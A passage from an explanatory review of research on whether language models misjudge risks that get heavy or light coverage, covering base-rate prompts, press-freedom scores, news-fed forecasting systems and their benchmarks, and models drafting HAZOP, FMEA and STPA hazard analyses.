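Cho and Koshiyama included 15 items that gave enough information to work out the probability, such as a graduate programme that accepts 25% of applicants or a fair die that has to land above 4. The tilt disappeared on these items. Every model gave matching answers to both halves of each pair, and the average Skew was exactly zero.

This test is easy, because the models only had to repeat a number or do simple arithmetic, but it shows that they don't override a stated rate with a general impression. Event counts had a similar effect in the conflict study, where they removed most of the difference between famous and neglected wars. A manager who can write "the import failed on 9 of the last 365 nights" therefore has little reason to worry about how many articles the model has read on the subject.

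Real cases rarely match a base rate exactly, and adjusting the rate to the case is harder than repeating it. In scenarios with no stated rate, adding one sentence of good or bad news, such as how much experience a founder had, moved GPT-5.4's estimates by about 20 points in total and Claude Sonnet's by about 26. Cho and Koshiyama don't report what happens when a question contains both a base rate and a vivid detail. A stated rate also helps only when somebody has counted the failures and thought to ask about them, so it doesn't help identify overlooked hazards.

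Warnings are easier to write than base rates, but they seem to help less. Cho and Koshiyama told GPT-5.4 that AI systems tend to overestimate good outcomes and underestimate bad ones, and asked it to correct for this. Its average estimate fell from 49.5 to 46.0, a drop they describe as about a third of its Skew. Skew is a poor measure of whether the warning worked, because a model that followed it perfectly would lower its estimates for success and raise those for failure by the same number of points, leaving its Skew unchanged.

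*CogBias* tried a more general instruction, to think carefully and rely only on objective facts, and accuracy on its judgement tasks fell by 4.4%. In 1978, psychologists explained the role of publicity and vividness to people, but this hardly helped them either.

### Places that report their own problems

Differences in how openly people write about what is wrong where they live may also distort models' estimates. Loaiza, Vestrelli and colleagues (2025), in *The Democratic Paradox in Large Language Models' Underestimation of Press Freedom*, gave six models the questionnaire behind the World Press Freedom Index, which the campaign group Reporters Without Borders compiles from the answers of journalists and other experts. The questionnaire has 117 multiple-choice questions, including one on whether a country licenses broadcasters transparently. The models answered for 180 countries, and the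 researchers converted the answers into scores out of 100 using nearly the same method as the index.

All six models rated most countries as less free than the experts had. DeepSeek's scores were lower than the experts' for 71% of countries and ChatGPT's for 97%, with average gaps of about 6 and 17 points. The gap was wider for freer countries, growing by about 2.5 points for every 10 points on the experts' index. It grew by 1.8 points for DeepSeek and 6.7 for Falcon, a model from the United Arab Emirates.

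Loaiza and colleagues suggest that this happens because journalists in free countries can publish stories about threats to the press, while journalists in repressive countries often can't. The training text would then contain too many complaints about such threats in free countries and too few about those in repressive ones. This would be ordinary reporting bias, in which a problem's chance of getting into print depends on the country. But the researchers didn't count such stories, so they haven't tested the idea, and their other results give it mixed support.

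The gap can widen without any influence from the news. Suppose a model avoids extreme answers, so that its score is 10 plus three quarters of the experts' score. A country that the experts put at 20 gets 25, and one they put at 80 gets 70. The gap, the experts' score minus the model's, grows by 2.5 points for every 10-point rise in the experts' score, just as in the pooled data. Random error in the experts' scores would also widen it. The same statistical effect makes people seem to overestimate rare causes of death and underestimate common ones.

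If franker reporting in freer countries explained the models' errors, the models should also rate repressive countries as too free. For a country with an expert score of 20, the researchers' fitted lines put Falcon about 8 points too high and DeepSeek about 1 point too high. The other four models match the experts or score below them, with ChatGPT 10 points too low. Something else must be lowering scores almost everywhere, because a lack of critical stories would raise them.

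The models' ratings of their home countries are even harder to explain this way. ChatGPT and Gemini both rated the United States more favourably than their scores for other countries would predict. They should have rated it especially harshly, because American journalists write freely about threats to the American press. DeepSeek rated China nearly 20 points above the experts, which could reflect post-training by a Chinese company or a larger share of censored Chinese text in its training data. Gemini and Falcon rated China harshly, perhaps because censorship there doesn't stop foreign reporters from writing about it.

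More candid reporting may well explain part of the pattern, but it can't explain all of it. Researchers could test this by counting articles criticising press restrictions in each country and adding that count to the regression. If the explanation is right, the link between freedom and underrating should shrink.

The same problem could arise outside politics. The Department of Veterans Affairs' inspector general published a detailed report on orders that went missing in the department's new electronic health record system in Spokane. A private hospital group that lost just as many orders might publish nothing. A model that compared the two from its training text alone would have good reason to judge the department's software more dangerous, but it could easily be wrong.

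### Examples planted in the question

Benchmarks of cognitive bias seem to offer a direct test of the availability heuristic. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models for 30 biases, including availability. In each availability test, a model estimates the probability of an outcome twice, once with a recent example of that outcome and once without.

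*CogBias*, which reuses the tests, reproduces one test of this kind. In it, a supply chain manager's company is about to release new diagnostic equipment, and a firm called MedEquip recently had a setback when its own tool failed. The model has to choose a probability of failure from 0% to 100% in steps of ten.

The score is the change between the two answers divided by the larger answer, so a rise from 40% to 50% scores 0.2. GPT-4o averaged 0.13 on a scale from −1 to 1. Even that small shift may not be a bias, because another company's failure with a similar product is evidence, though not very strong, that such products fail.

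A larger problem is that these tests don't involve the model's memory. In the 1970s studies of risk, researchers thought the heuristic worked through what people remembered from years of reading newspapers. Malberg and colleagues put the example in the prompt and didn't vary how often the outcome had appeared in the model's training text. A model could pass their test by ignoring every planted anecdote and still overestimate the risk of plane crashes because it learned from so many articles about them. A model with accurate initial estimates would fail if it changed its answer after every anecdote. The test is more relevant to models that read documents before they answer.

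*CogBias* has a category called "Availability & Salience", but its experiments don't measure whether models overestimate heavily reported dangers. It scores this category and three others, including framing, together on a single task. A model compares two answers, then compares them again in the opposite order, and counts as biased if it picks whichever came first both times. GPT-4o-mini did this in 30% of cases, Llama-3.3-70B in 56% and Qwen2.5-72B in 66%. The paper suggests that models may give too much weight to information that is frequent in their training text, but it doesn't test this.

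### The missing experiment on causes of death

The obvious experiment is to ask models how many people die of each cause in a year, as psychologists have asked people since 1978. A limited search found no study that has done this. The closest work is a benchmark in *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether models know real-world distributions rather than single facts such as the capital of England. Research that combines language models with death records usually has another purpose. For example, *Coding historical causes of death data with Large Language Models* (Pedersen, Islam and colleagues, 2024) had models assign standard medical codes to the deaths of 19,361 people in nineteenth-century British registers.

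A researcher could easily run the experiment by asking a model about the 41 causes of death in the original study, plus some that it left out, such as terrorism, in many different wordings. Some questions would ask for deaths per year, some for the more common of two causes, and others would ask the model to name the greatest dangers to life. Official statistics would provide *r*, and counting mentions of each cause in the OLMo models' public training text would provide *d*. Testing the pretrained and post-trained versions separately would show which stage any distortion came from.

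The count should include more than news. *Hollywood's misrepresentation of death* (2024) compared deaths in films with US mortality records for 2021 and found that films greatly overrepresent suicide. The Oregon newspaper from 1975 underrepresented it, reporting almost ten times as many homicides as suicides. A model's training text contains plot summaries and film reviews as well as newspapers, so a researcher who counted only news could badly misjudge how much that text emphasizes suicide.

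The inheritance regression would then estimate *b*, the effect of more writing at a fixed number of deaths. If the whole training text favoured homicide over suicide as strongly as that newspaper did, a *b* of 0.5 would inflate the model's estimate for homicide about threefold relative to suicide. The researcher could also rank the causes by the model's estimates and apply Pachur's measure of distortion, which would measure models and people on the same scale.

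For well-known causes, *b* will most likely be near zero when the question asks for a number, because models have learned the official figures. The naming question might give a different result even for the same causes. Neither result would be much evidence about hazards that nobody tabulates.

A second set of questions would therefore need to cover harms that somebody has counted but not published, such as the software faults in a hospital's own log. The researcher could ask a model what share of a year's faults came from each of failed imports, expired passwords, misrouted orders and attacks, and compare its answer with the log. The model couldn't have memorised those figures, so it would have to infer them from what people have written about hospital software, and the effect of that writing would be much easier to see.

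## What changes when a forecasting model reads the news

Some forecasting systems search for recent articles and give them to the model along with the user's question. The amount of news coverage a risk gets can then affect the answer even if training left no skew. If journalists wrote about hackers attacking hospitals this month and nobody wrote about stopped imports, the model will read about hackers. How much this matters depends on the system. Articles made small models badly overestimate how likely events were, but the best systems search far more and now forecast about as well as the best people.

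### From a question to a probability

Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, tested a common design on questions such as whether China would lift its ban on Bitcoin by 30 June. The system works in five steps:

1. A language model writes five search queries.
2. Search software finds the 20 articles closest in meaning to the queries and the question, all from the 60 days before the forecast.
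3. The model rates each article's relevance from 1 to 6, and the system keeps up to ten that score at least 4.
4. The model condenses these articles into bullet points.
5. The model reasons its way to a probability five times, and the system takes the median.

This procedure favours events that journalists covered. A news archive might contain a report that officials discussed legalising Bitcoin, but it won't contain daily reports that the ban is still in force. The relevance rating can't correct this, because it only measures whether an article bears on the question.

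Researchers usually grade such forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability *p* and the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25. If a share π of the events happen and a forecaster gives the same answer *q* every time, the score works out as

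π(1 − π) + (q − π)²

The second term is the penalty for forecasts that are too high or too low on average. It also appears in the score of a forecaster whose answers vary, where *q* is the average answer.

### Articles raised the forecasts

Lu and Zhang used 500 questions from forecasting websites, of which 15% resolved yes. They tested two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Hermes-3-8B, with and without articles.

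| Forecaster | Average forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.127 |
| Qwen, no articles | 0.33 | 0.159 |
| Qwen, with articles | 0.49 | 0.250 |
| Qwen, with articles and base-rate instruction | 0.39 | 0.184 |
| Hermes, no articles | 0.42 | 0.192 |
| Hermes, with articles | 0.48 | 0.226 |

With articles, Qwen did no better than a forecaster who always says 50%. The penalty for an average forecast that is too high rose from about 0.03 to 0.12, which accounts for roughly nine tenths of the damage to its score. Qwen and Hermes both became too confident that events would happen, even though the articles made them slightly better at telling likely events from unlikely ones. The chance that Qwen gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen question that resolved yes than to one that resolved no rose from 0.71 to 0.72. For Hermes, it rose from 0.72 to 0.75.

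The average forecast was 0.20 on questions with no retrieved article and 0.46 on those with three to five. That comparison exaggerates the effect of the articles because the questions differ, and journalists may well write more about events that are about to happen. Qwen's rise from 0.33 to 0.49 is better evidence because both averages cover the same 500 questions.

A control experiment also supports a causal effect. Lu and Zhang added five invented articles to each question's archive, all written to give balanced coverage of the topic. Average forecasts still rose, by 0.036 for Qwen, 0.029 for Hermes and 0.070 for Qwen with the base-rate instruction. One possible reason is that giving both outcomes equal space makes them look equally likely, though events of this kind happen only 15% of the time.

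News can't have caused all the inflation, since Qwen's average was already 0.33 without news. *OptimismBench* found that models also tend to favour whichever outcome a question names.

Two changes reduced the error. In one, Lu and Zhang told Qwen to consider base rates and discount speculative coverage, and kept only the five most relevant articles. Its Brier score improved from 0.250 to 0.184, but because they changed the instruction and the filter together, the instruction may not account for all of the improvement. In the other, the model made a separate forecast from each article, plus one without any, and the system took the median. This brought the score to 0.222. Neither version did as well as Qwen with no articles.

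### When news helps and when it hurts

Larger models have a more mixed record. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, gave four models 150 questions from prediction markets, 25 on each of six topics, with and without up to ten news snippets. The models were GPT-5, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Their published results give these shares of correct yes-or-no answers:

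| Topic | Four models, no news | Four models, news | GPT-5, no news | GPT-5, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% | 52% | 56% |
| Finance | 47% | 59% | 56% | 60% |
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% | 84% | 84% |
| Politics | 67% | 68% | 64% | 72% |
| Sports | 52% | 59% | 52% | 56% |
| Technology | 68% | 58% | 68% | 68% |

On average, news helped with finance and sports and hurt with entertainment and technology, and these effects nearly cancelled out. But GPT-5, the newest of the four models, didn't lose accuracy on any topic. For a single model, one question changes accuracy by four percentage points, so most of these differences could easily be chance.

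The study's Brier scores are harder to use. GPT-4.1 answered 88% of the geopolitics questions correctly but had a Brier score of 0.40. At that accuracy, its score could not exceed 0.34 if its probabilities agreed with its answers. Some models may have reported their confidence in a "no" where the formula needed the probability of a "yes".

Karkar and Chopra also read the models' reasoning and found that news led to mistakes in three ways. The first was that models gave too much weight to recent events. Without news, one model correctly predicted that the S&P 500 would not be above 6,050 on 13 June, but it changed its prediction when given snippets about record highs.

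Rumours caused a similar mistake. A model correctly predicted, with 85% confidence, that US tariffs on China would not exceed 150% by the end of June, but it changed its answer after reading headlines describing such a rise as likely. The correct answer depended on whether a government would act on that possibility before the deadline.

The third mistake was misreading the question. A model without news was asked whether "MATS applications" would open in March. It took MATS to be an academic programme and answered correctly. With news, the search returned articles about the Mid-America Trucking Show, which has the same initials, and the model answered a question about trucks. This is the clearest case of salience causing an error, because the better-known meaning displaced the one that fitted the question. A hospital manager who asks about a "failed import" could have the same problem if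 the search returns articles about customs delays.

### Test questions written from the news

If the test questions also come from the news, a forecaster that expects too much to happen can look accurate. Waiting for events to happen takes months, so researchers often test models on past events that the models shouldn't know about. Some use a language model to turn news articles into questions that someone could supposedly have asked beforehand.

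Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that news favours events that happen and rarely reports that something, as expected, did not. An article about a factory closing becomes a question about whether that factory will close, and the answer is yes. Reporters rarely write about the factories that stayed open that week, so few questions are generated about them.

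The share of questions that resolve yes can have a large effect on test results. Suppose one forecaster always answers 0.49 and another always answers 0.15. If 15% of the questions resolve yes, their Brier scores, for which lower is better, are about 0.24 and 0.13. If half resolve yes, the scores are 0.25 and 0.37, so the forecaster with the inflated estimate wins even though its forecasts haven't improved.

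Researchers can balance the answers by rewriting some questions to resolve the other way, but the wording may still reveal the answer. One dataset asked whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. It's hard to imagine anyone asking that before the body was found. Paleka and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of the dataset's questions are overly specific in this way, though they admit this judgement is subjective. Even weak classifiers answered over 80% of its yes-or-no questions correctly.

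Journalists also write less about things that have ended. If a company shuts down, a test built from news articles is unlikely to include a question about its revenue two quarters later, although a forecaster could sensibly have asked it a year earlier. Such a test would contain many questions about software outages and very few about months when hospital software ran normally.

### How the best systems use news

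ForecastBench avoids hindsight by asking about events that haven't happened yet. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs it, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate forecasts. According to the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, half of the overall score comes from market questions, which are taken from forecasting sites and include whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. The other half comes from dataset questions, which software generates from statistics such as share prices and conflict events.

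In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41 in a test of whether it was equally accurate, and systems from xAI and Google DeepMind had values between 0.14 and 0.16. These values are compatible with equal accuracy but don't establish it. They still suggest that reading news doesn't necessarily ruin a model's forecasts, because Cassi's system reads a great deal of it. The system breaks each question into smaller ones, runs searches for each, filters the results for relevance and recency, and combines forecasts from several models.

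*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar system in more detail. Ten agents research each question independently, and each chooses its next search based on what it has already found. A supervisor model then looks for disagreements among the agents and runs further searches to resolve them, often by looking up a base rate. It replaces the agents' average forecast only when it is highly confident in the change.

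On one set of ForecastBench questions, the agents' average scored 0.1230 without search and 0.1140 with the best search (lower is better). A fixed set of queries on a weaker search service gave 0.1217, so even crude searching didn't hurt. This suggests that forecasts got worse in Lu and Zhang's experiment more because the models were small than because of the search procedure, although the two studies used different questions. The complete system scored 0.1076, compared with 0.1110 for superforecasters.

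Those events were already over, and search engines sometimes return pages from after the supposed date of the forecast. So Alur and colleagues also tested the system on open markets. On the 64 that closed within days, it scored 0.1002 with search. Without search it scored 0.3609, far worse than always saying 50%. A model without current news is at a severe disadvantage when the outcome depends on that week's events.

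*Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) had a model keep a note of its current probability, the evidence for and against, and the questions still open. The model revised this note after each search instead of just accumulating articles. Removing search lowered the model's score by 4.6 points, and removing the note lowered it by 3.0, on the Brier Index, a conversion of Brier scores where always guessing 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100. The drop from removing search came mostly from market questions. On dataset questions, the model could still fetch the statistics directly, so it hardly needed articles.

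Murphy gave the models the historical rate for each broad type of dataset question. The full system gained almost nothing, because it could find more specific figures itself. A model without search or other tools did much worse, with its score falling from 59.8 to 51.9, because the supplied rates were too general for the questions and it had no way to check them. A base rate for all hospital software faults could mislead a model about the nightly import in the same way.

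### Correcting the probabilities afterwards

Both systems also apply a statistical correction called Platt scaling to their final probabilities. It works on the logarithm of the odds:

log(p′ / (1 − p′)) = a + d × log(p / (1 − p))

Here *p* is the original forecast and *p′* the corrected one. Developers normally fit *a* and *d* to past forecasts with known outcomes. A *d* above 1 pushes forecasts away from 50%, and a negative *a* lowers them all.

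Alur and colleagues found that models hedge too much, answering 0.6 when 0.85 would be right, and suspect that post-training is the cause. To correct for this, they set *a* to 0 and *d* to √3 (about 1.73), a value from earlier research, which changes a forecast of 0.60 to 0.67 and one of 0.15 to 0.05. In a comparison of correction methods, this improved their system's Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076, a bigger gain than the final system's lead over superforecasters. To compare the system with superforecasters fairly, they also applied the correction to the superforecasters' predictions, and their system still scored better.

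This correction addresses hedging and would do little about inflation from news. It would lower Qwen's average answer only from 0.49 to 0.48. If exciting coverage had raised a forecast from 0.15 to 0.60, the correction would raise it further. Lowering 0.49 to 0.15 would require an *a* of about −1.7, and the same adjustment would lower a well-founded forecast of 0.80 to 0.42. Murphy's version partly avoids this problem by fitting a different *a* for each source of questions. But a developer needs a record of outcomes to fit *a*, and nobody has one for most of the hazards on a hospital manager's list.

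### Are the systems really as good as the best people?

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) objects that ForecastBench compares human forecasts from July 2024 with AI systems that keep improving. The superforecasters also worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although Good Judgment Project research found that teams do better than individuals. Good Judgment has a stake in the comparison because it sells superforecasters' forecasts, but the Forecasting Research Institute itself accepts that the comparison becomes less reliable over time.

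People and AI systems answered different questions, so the benchmark compares how far each beat the market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that on the 57 market questions from 2024 that have resolved, the superforecasters scored 0.0830 and the market 0.1003, a lead of 0.0173. It puts Cassi's lead, on the later questions Cassi answered, at 0.0220. These leads are comparable only if the market was about as easy to beat in both periods.

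The superforecasters saw a recent market price with each question, as do many of the AI systems, and a system could do well by copying that price. Dominus found that 442 of 527 entries scored significantly worse than the market. Without the price, the institute's own basic models did little better than always answering 50%. Stronger systems depend less on the price. When Alur and colleagues withheld market prices, their system scored 0.085 on ForecastBench's market questions, still better than the market's 0.096.

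Good Judgment also argues that a system tied to market prices will overreact whenever traders do. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, futures traders increasingly bet that the Federal Reserve would stop raising interest rates. Superforecasters barely changed their forecasts, which proved correct.

The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026 but had published no results from it by early December. Metaculus, a forecasting website, has more recent human forecasts from tournaments in which AI systems and its best human forecasters answer the same questions in the same period. The team of top AI systems trailed the human team by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a gap of 0.26 points, far too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the ten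 human forecasters still beat every individual AI system. The objection that the human forecasts are old is therefore a fair criticism of ForecastBench, but the evidence for near-parity no longer depends on those forecasts.

Good forecasting systems also seem to be less swayed by news than small models are. In its standard prompt, Metaculus asks a model to describe what would happen if nothing changed, and to give that outcome extra weight because "the world changes slowly most of the time". All of Metaculus's own systems use this prompt, so we can't tell from the tournaments how much it helps. FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, reports that most of the wins it examined for Claude Opus 5 were correct predictions that something would not happen by a deadline. Qwen's habit of expecting events would have hurt its accuracy most on those questions.

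### Rare harms and slow harms

Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, considers AI systems equal to or better than the best people on traditional forecasting questions, and says that researchers now need to learn how this success decays on other kinds of questions. One good reason to expect some decay on rare harms is that the Brier score barely penalizes errors in small probabilities. Suppose a failure has a 0.1% chance of happening and a system always says 1%. The system overestimates the risk tenfold, but this adds only (0.01 − 0.001)², or 0.00008, to its average score. The difference between Alur and colleagues' system and the superforecasters was about 40 times as large. A system could therefore match superforecasters on a benchmark and still be wrong by a factor of ten about every rare hazard.

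Adding more questions would help only slowly. A thousand questions about events with a 0.1% chance would produce one such event on average, and often none. Forecasts of catastrophes are even harder to test. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people about long-term threats to humanity, including nuclear war and AI. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* could score them on only 38 near-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Accuracy on those questions is some evidence of good judgement, but its link to the accuracy of the long-term forecasts remains untested.

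Slow harms rarely fit a forecasting benchmark, which needs a date and a rule for deciding the answer. A gradual loss of skill among hospital schedulers has neither. Somebody could turn it into a question about error rates next March, but only if the hospital measured errors consistently. Paleka and colleagues add that forecasting sites favour topics that competitive forecasters find interesting, and they see little evidence that success on current benchmarks carries over to other questions.

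The best systems also do well partly because they can look up useful data, such as market prices and decades of statistics for a question about interest rates. For the nightly import, they would have only news stories about other hospital troubles, and no forecasting benchmark has tested whether a strong system would recognise how little it can learn from those stories.

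## Hazard analyses drafted with language models

A forecasting system answers questions that people have already asked, but most of the work in a hazard analysis is identifying the hazards. A model that could correctly judge every hazard it was given might still leave out one that could kill a patient. Safety engineers faced this problem long before language models existed, because people also start with the dangers that come to mind. They developed methods that make an analyst examine every part of a system, even those nobody worries about. When researchers tried these methods with language models, the models found some hazards that experts had overlooked and missed some rare ones. It is still unclear whether models mostly miss the hazards that people seldom write about.

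### Methods that don't rely on memory

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team goes through a plant's design one section at a time, combining each relevant quantity with a fixed set of guide words, such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse". For a pipe, the team considers what would happen with no flow, more flow, less flow and reverse flow. Because the team applies every guide word, it considers reverse flow even if no member has heard of an accident involving it. If a hospital's managers treated referrals as a flow, "no" would prompt them to consider a night when the referral import stops, and "less" a night when it copies only some of the referrals.

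In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts list a machine's parts or a process's steps and write down how each one could fail and what would follow. They score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity (S), occurrence (O) and difficulty of detection (D), and multiply the scores to get a risk priority number, which helps them decide what to fix first. Analysts using FMEA will find the stopped import as long as somebody lists the import as a step. The method is weaker on harm that arises while every part works, as when the ferries set off the rental cars' anti-theft devices.

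Engineers designed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to cover that kind of harm too. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, summarise its steps:

1. Name the losses to prevent, such as a patient's death, and the hazards, meaning conditions that could lead to those losses.
2. Draw a diagram of who or what controls each process, including the commands they give and the feedback they get.
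3. For every command, or control action, look for ways in which it could be unsafe.
4. Work out what could cause each unsafe control action.

A control action can be unsafe in four ways. The controller may fail to give it when it is needed, may give it when it does harm, may give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or may stop it too soon or continue it too long.

### The nightly import in STPA

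In the invented hospital, the loss is that a patient is harmed by a lack of care. The hazard is that a patient with a valid referral isn't on any clinic's list. The controller is a scheduling program, and its control action is copying the day's new referrals from another database at 1 a.m.

| Type | Unsafe control action | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The program doesn't start the copy, and the clinics' lists still look complete | A password expired |
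| Given when harmful | The program copies an old file over the current list and erases referrals that clerks typed in by hand | Technicians restored the other database from a backup |
| Wrong time or order | The program starts the copy before the day's referrals have arrived | Another department moved its upload from midnight to 2 a.m. |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The program stops after 30 minutes and leaves the remaining referrals behind | Referrals have increased since somebody set the time limit |

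The expired password is a mundane failure that an experienced technician might well think of. The mistimed copy is a structural failure, in which both departments' programs run on schedule and finish without an error, but every referral reaches its clinic a day late. A free-form list of "risks of hospital software" would probably miss it, because it has no common name and involves no broken part. An analyst who follows STPA has a good chance of finding it, because the method requires considering the timing of every control action.

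STPA still depends on memory when the analyst draws the diagram. An analyst who forgets the nightly import won't ask any of the four questions about it. The method is also laborious. Raeisdanaei and colleagues calculate that a small system with 20 control actions can produce 80 unsafe control actions and 320 scenarios for how they might arise. That workload is a large part of why people give the job to a language model.

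### Early trials

Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, tried ChatGPT on three versions of a water heater. They described the heater in simple sentences and asked 78 questions based on STPA's guide phrases, such as whether switching the heater on too early could make the water dangerously hot. They judged every word of the answers. Correct and useful content appeared in 64% of the answers but made up only 35% of the words.

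The answers got worse as the heater got more complicated. About 11% of the words were incorrect for the simplest version and 36% for the most complex. In one answer, ChatGPT wrote that the tank's inlet valve had no effect on the temperature of the water coming out, although cold water flowing in would cool the tank. Errors about how parts affect each other are especially worrying for structural hazards.

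Diemert and Weber also told ChatGPT which events were dangerous and that there were no others. When it wasn't told there were no others, it had suggested more, such as the water freezing. Their trial therefore shows how well the model judged hazards it was asked about, but provides little evidence of which ones it would have named.

Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, came closer to testing what a model finds. They compared the unsafe control actions ChatGPT identified with those in experts' published analyses of a car's emergency brake and an electricity management system. When they asked for the whole analysis at once, ChatGPT found some new items but missed some of the experts'. When they went through the method one step at a time, it found all the experts' items and more. It did best when experts studied each answer before asking the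 next question, so its best results partly reflect those experts' work. ChatGPT may also have seen the published analyses in training.

More detailed instructions had mixed results. Qi and colleagues asked ChatGPT about 38 control actions in three ways: with a plain question, with general advice about its role and output, and with STPA instructions that named all four types of unsafe control action. The STPA instructions raised the share of correct items by about nine percentage points over the plain question. But they produced 1.5 fewer correct items per control action than the general advice, a barely significant difference. Qi and colleagues suggest that the narrower instructions made ChatGPT more cautious.

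In *Beyond Words*, Esposito, Palagiano and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with two human analysts, who had three and five years' experience, on 357 excerpts from an Italian security company's past risk analyses. The researchers tested each model alone and with a search of relevant laws and standards. They also tested a version of GPT-3.5 fine-tuned on other analyses from the company.

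| Analyst | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.891 | 0.892 |
| Models alone | 0.893 | 0.514 |
| Models with document search | 0.958 | 0.477 |
| Fine-tuned model | 0.984 | 0.827 |

The models caught a larger share of the real risks (recall) than the people did, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.158). The people had significantly higher precision.

A model can easily achieve high recall by calling everything risky. GPT-3.5 with document search had a recall of 1, and its precision and overall accuracy were both 0.468, which is only possible if it never called an excerpt safe. The fine-tuned model's result is more impressive because its precision was also high.

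Three more experienced reviewers could also accept real risks that the company's original analyses had missed. Models with document search found such risks in 52% of scenarios and models alone in 18%, while the people and the fine-tuned model found none. The fine-tuned model may have learned to repeat the company's past emphasis, but the reviewers found none of its answers usable, so the format of those answers could also explain the result.

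### Newer trials and their weaknesses

In *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support*, Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues (2026) reviewed 90 papers on language models in safety engineering to see what the models offer makers of medical devices. Studies that relied mainly on prompting, the most common approach, showed that models quickly produce useful candidates. These studies also reported that models missed rare hazards, wrote generic or duplicate entries, left assumptions unstated and made weak suggestions for reducing risk. The review doesn't give rates for these problems, so it can't show how much more often models miss rare hazards than common ones.

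Gangopadhyay and colleagues also warn that many studies use public examples, which a model may have seen in training. A manufacturer's analysis depends on private design documents and complaints that the model has never seen. Good results on a textbook example may therefore not carry over to a new infusion pump or to one hospital's scheduling software.

Scoring is another weakness, because a worksheet can closely resemble an expert's and still be mostly wrong. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, gave four models the same diagram of pipes and instruments and compared their worksheets with an expert's. All four scored above 86% for similarity, but only 19% to 37% of their accident scenarios were valid. Most of the safeguards the models suggested were procedures.

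In *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025) had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out STPA and another systems-based method without help. Both models failed to use systems thinking or to follow up on their own earlier answers. This is the most direct sign that models might do badly on structural hazards. However, these models are well behind today's best, and people could at least have corrected them between steps.

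### Hazards that experts overlooked

The best argument for using models is that they were trained on far more accident reports than any analyst could read. Investigators of a spectacular explosion also write about deferred maintenance and broken alarms, so a model can draw on those details even if newspapers reported only the explosion. Qi and colleagues expect models to be most useful for hazards that are well known in general but that a team forgets when it studies its own system. Raeisdanaei and colleagues add that a model could offset an engineer's confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence that a design works over evidence that it doesn't.

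A trial in radiotherapy supports this argument. Staff at a cancer centre in Texas had carried out two FMEAs of their Radiation Planning Assistant, software that plans patients' treatment automatically. For *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, Nair, Court and colleagues (2026) had physicists, engineers and software developers ask four language models what else could go wrong. The models suggested 190 failures. The team rejected 44 as vague, implausible or irrelevant and 67 as duplicates, which left 79 that the earlier analyses had missed.

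The experts gave the highest scores to three failures of responsibility. In one, users skip a quality check because they assume the software or a colleague has done it. In another, each person leaves the checking to someone else. In the third, nobody has the job of validating the outlines that the software draws on a patient's scan. The ten highest-scoring failures also included wrong user permissions and the export of an old draft of a treatment plan. Two groups of users in South Africa found several of the suggestions plausible but thought their own safeguards made many of them unlikely.

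These results count against the idea that models can't find mundane or structural hazards, but the models had a lot of help. The people questioning them had at least three years' experience with the software and steered them through many rounds, and one gave a model the user manual. The team also removed every failure that the earlier analyses had found, so the trial can't show how many of those the models would have missed.

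The experts may also have screened out structural hazards. For example, they rejected the suggestion "hesitation to raise concerns or ask questions". It is vague, but staff who are afraid to speak up can let a dangerous plan go ahead. A reviewer who wants each failure tied to one step of the workflow will tend to discard hazards that affect every step.

Models that get less help may produce more predictable lists. Marchi and Corbetta (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence-Related Risks in Interventional Pulmonology*, asked five recent models for a ranked list of ten risks of using AI in lung procedures. All five ranked technical errors and automation bias (people's tendency to trust a machine too readily) as the top two risks, so the invented hospital manager's list, which starts with hackers, isn't necessarily typical.

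All five models also listed deskilling, the loss of doctors' skills as they come to rely on AI, but none ranked it above third. In an earlier survey by Marchi and Corbetta, 89% of specialists rated deskilling a high priority for research, a larger share than for any other item. Marchi and Corbetta suggest that models may give too little weight to risks that clinicians consider most important. That is possible, but the survey was about deskilling, and the risk that most needs research may not be the most dangerous one.

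### What a missed hazard proves

A model may miss a rare hazard for reasons other than how seldom people write about it. Identifying the hazard may require a private document, or it may have ranked eleventh when the user asked for ten hazards. The model may also have misunderstood how the parts interact, as ChatGPT did with the water heater. People miss hazards too, as the 79 additions to the radiotherapy analyses show.

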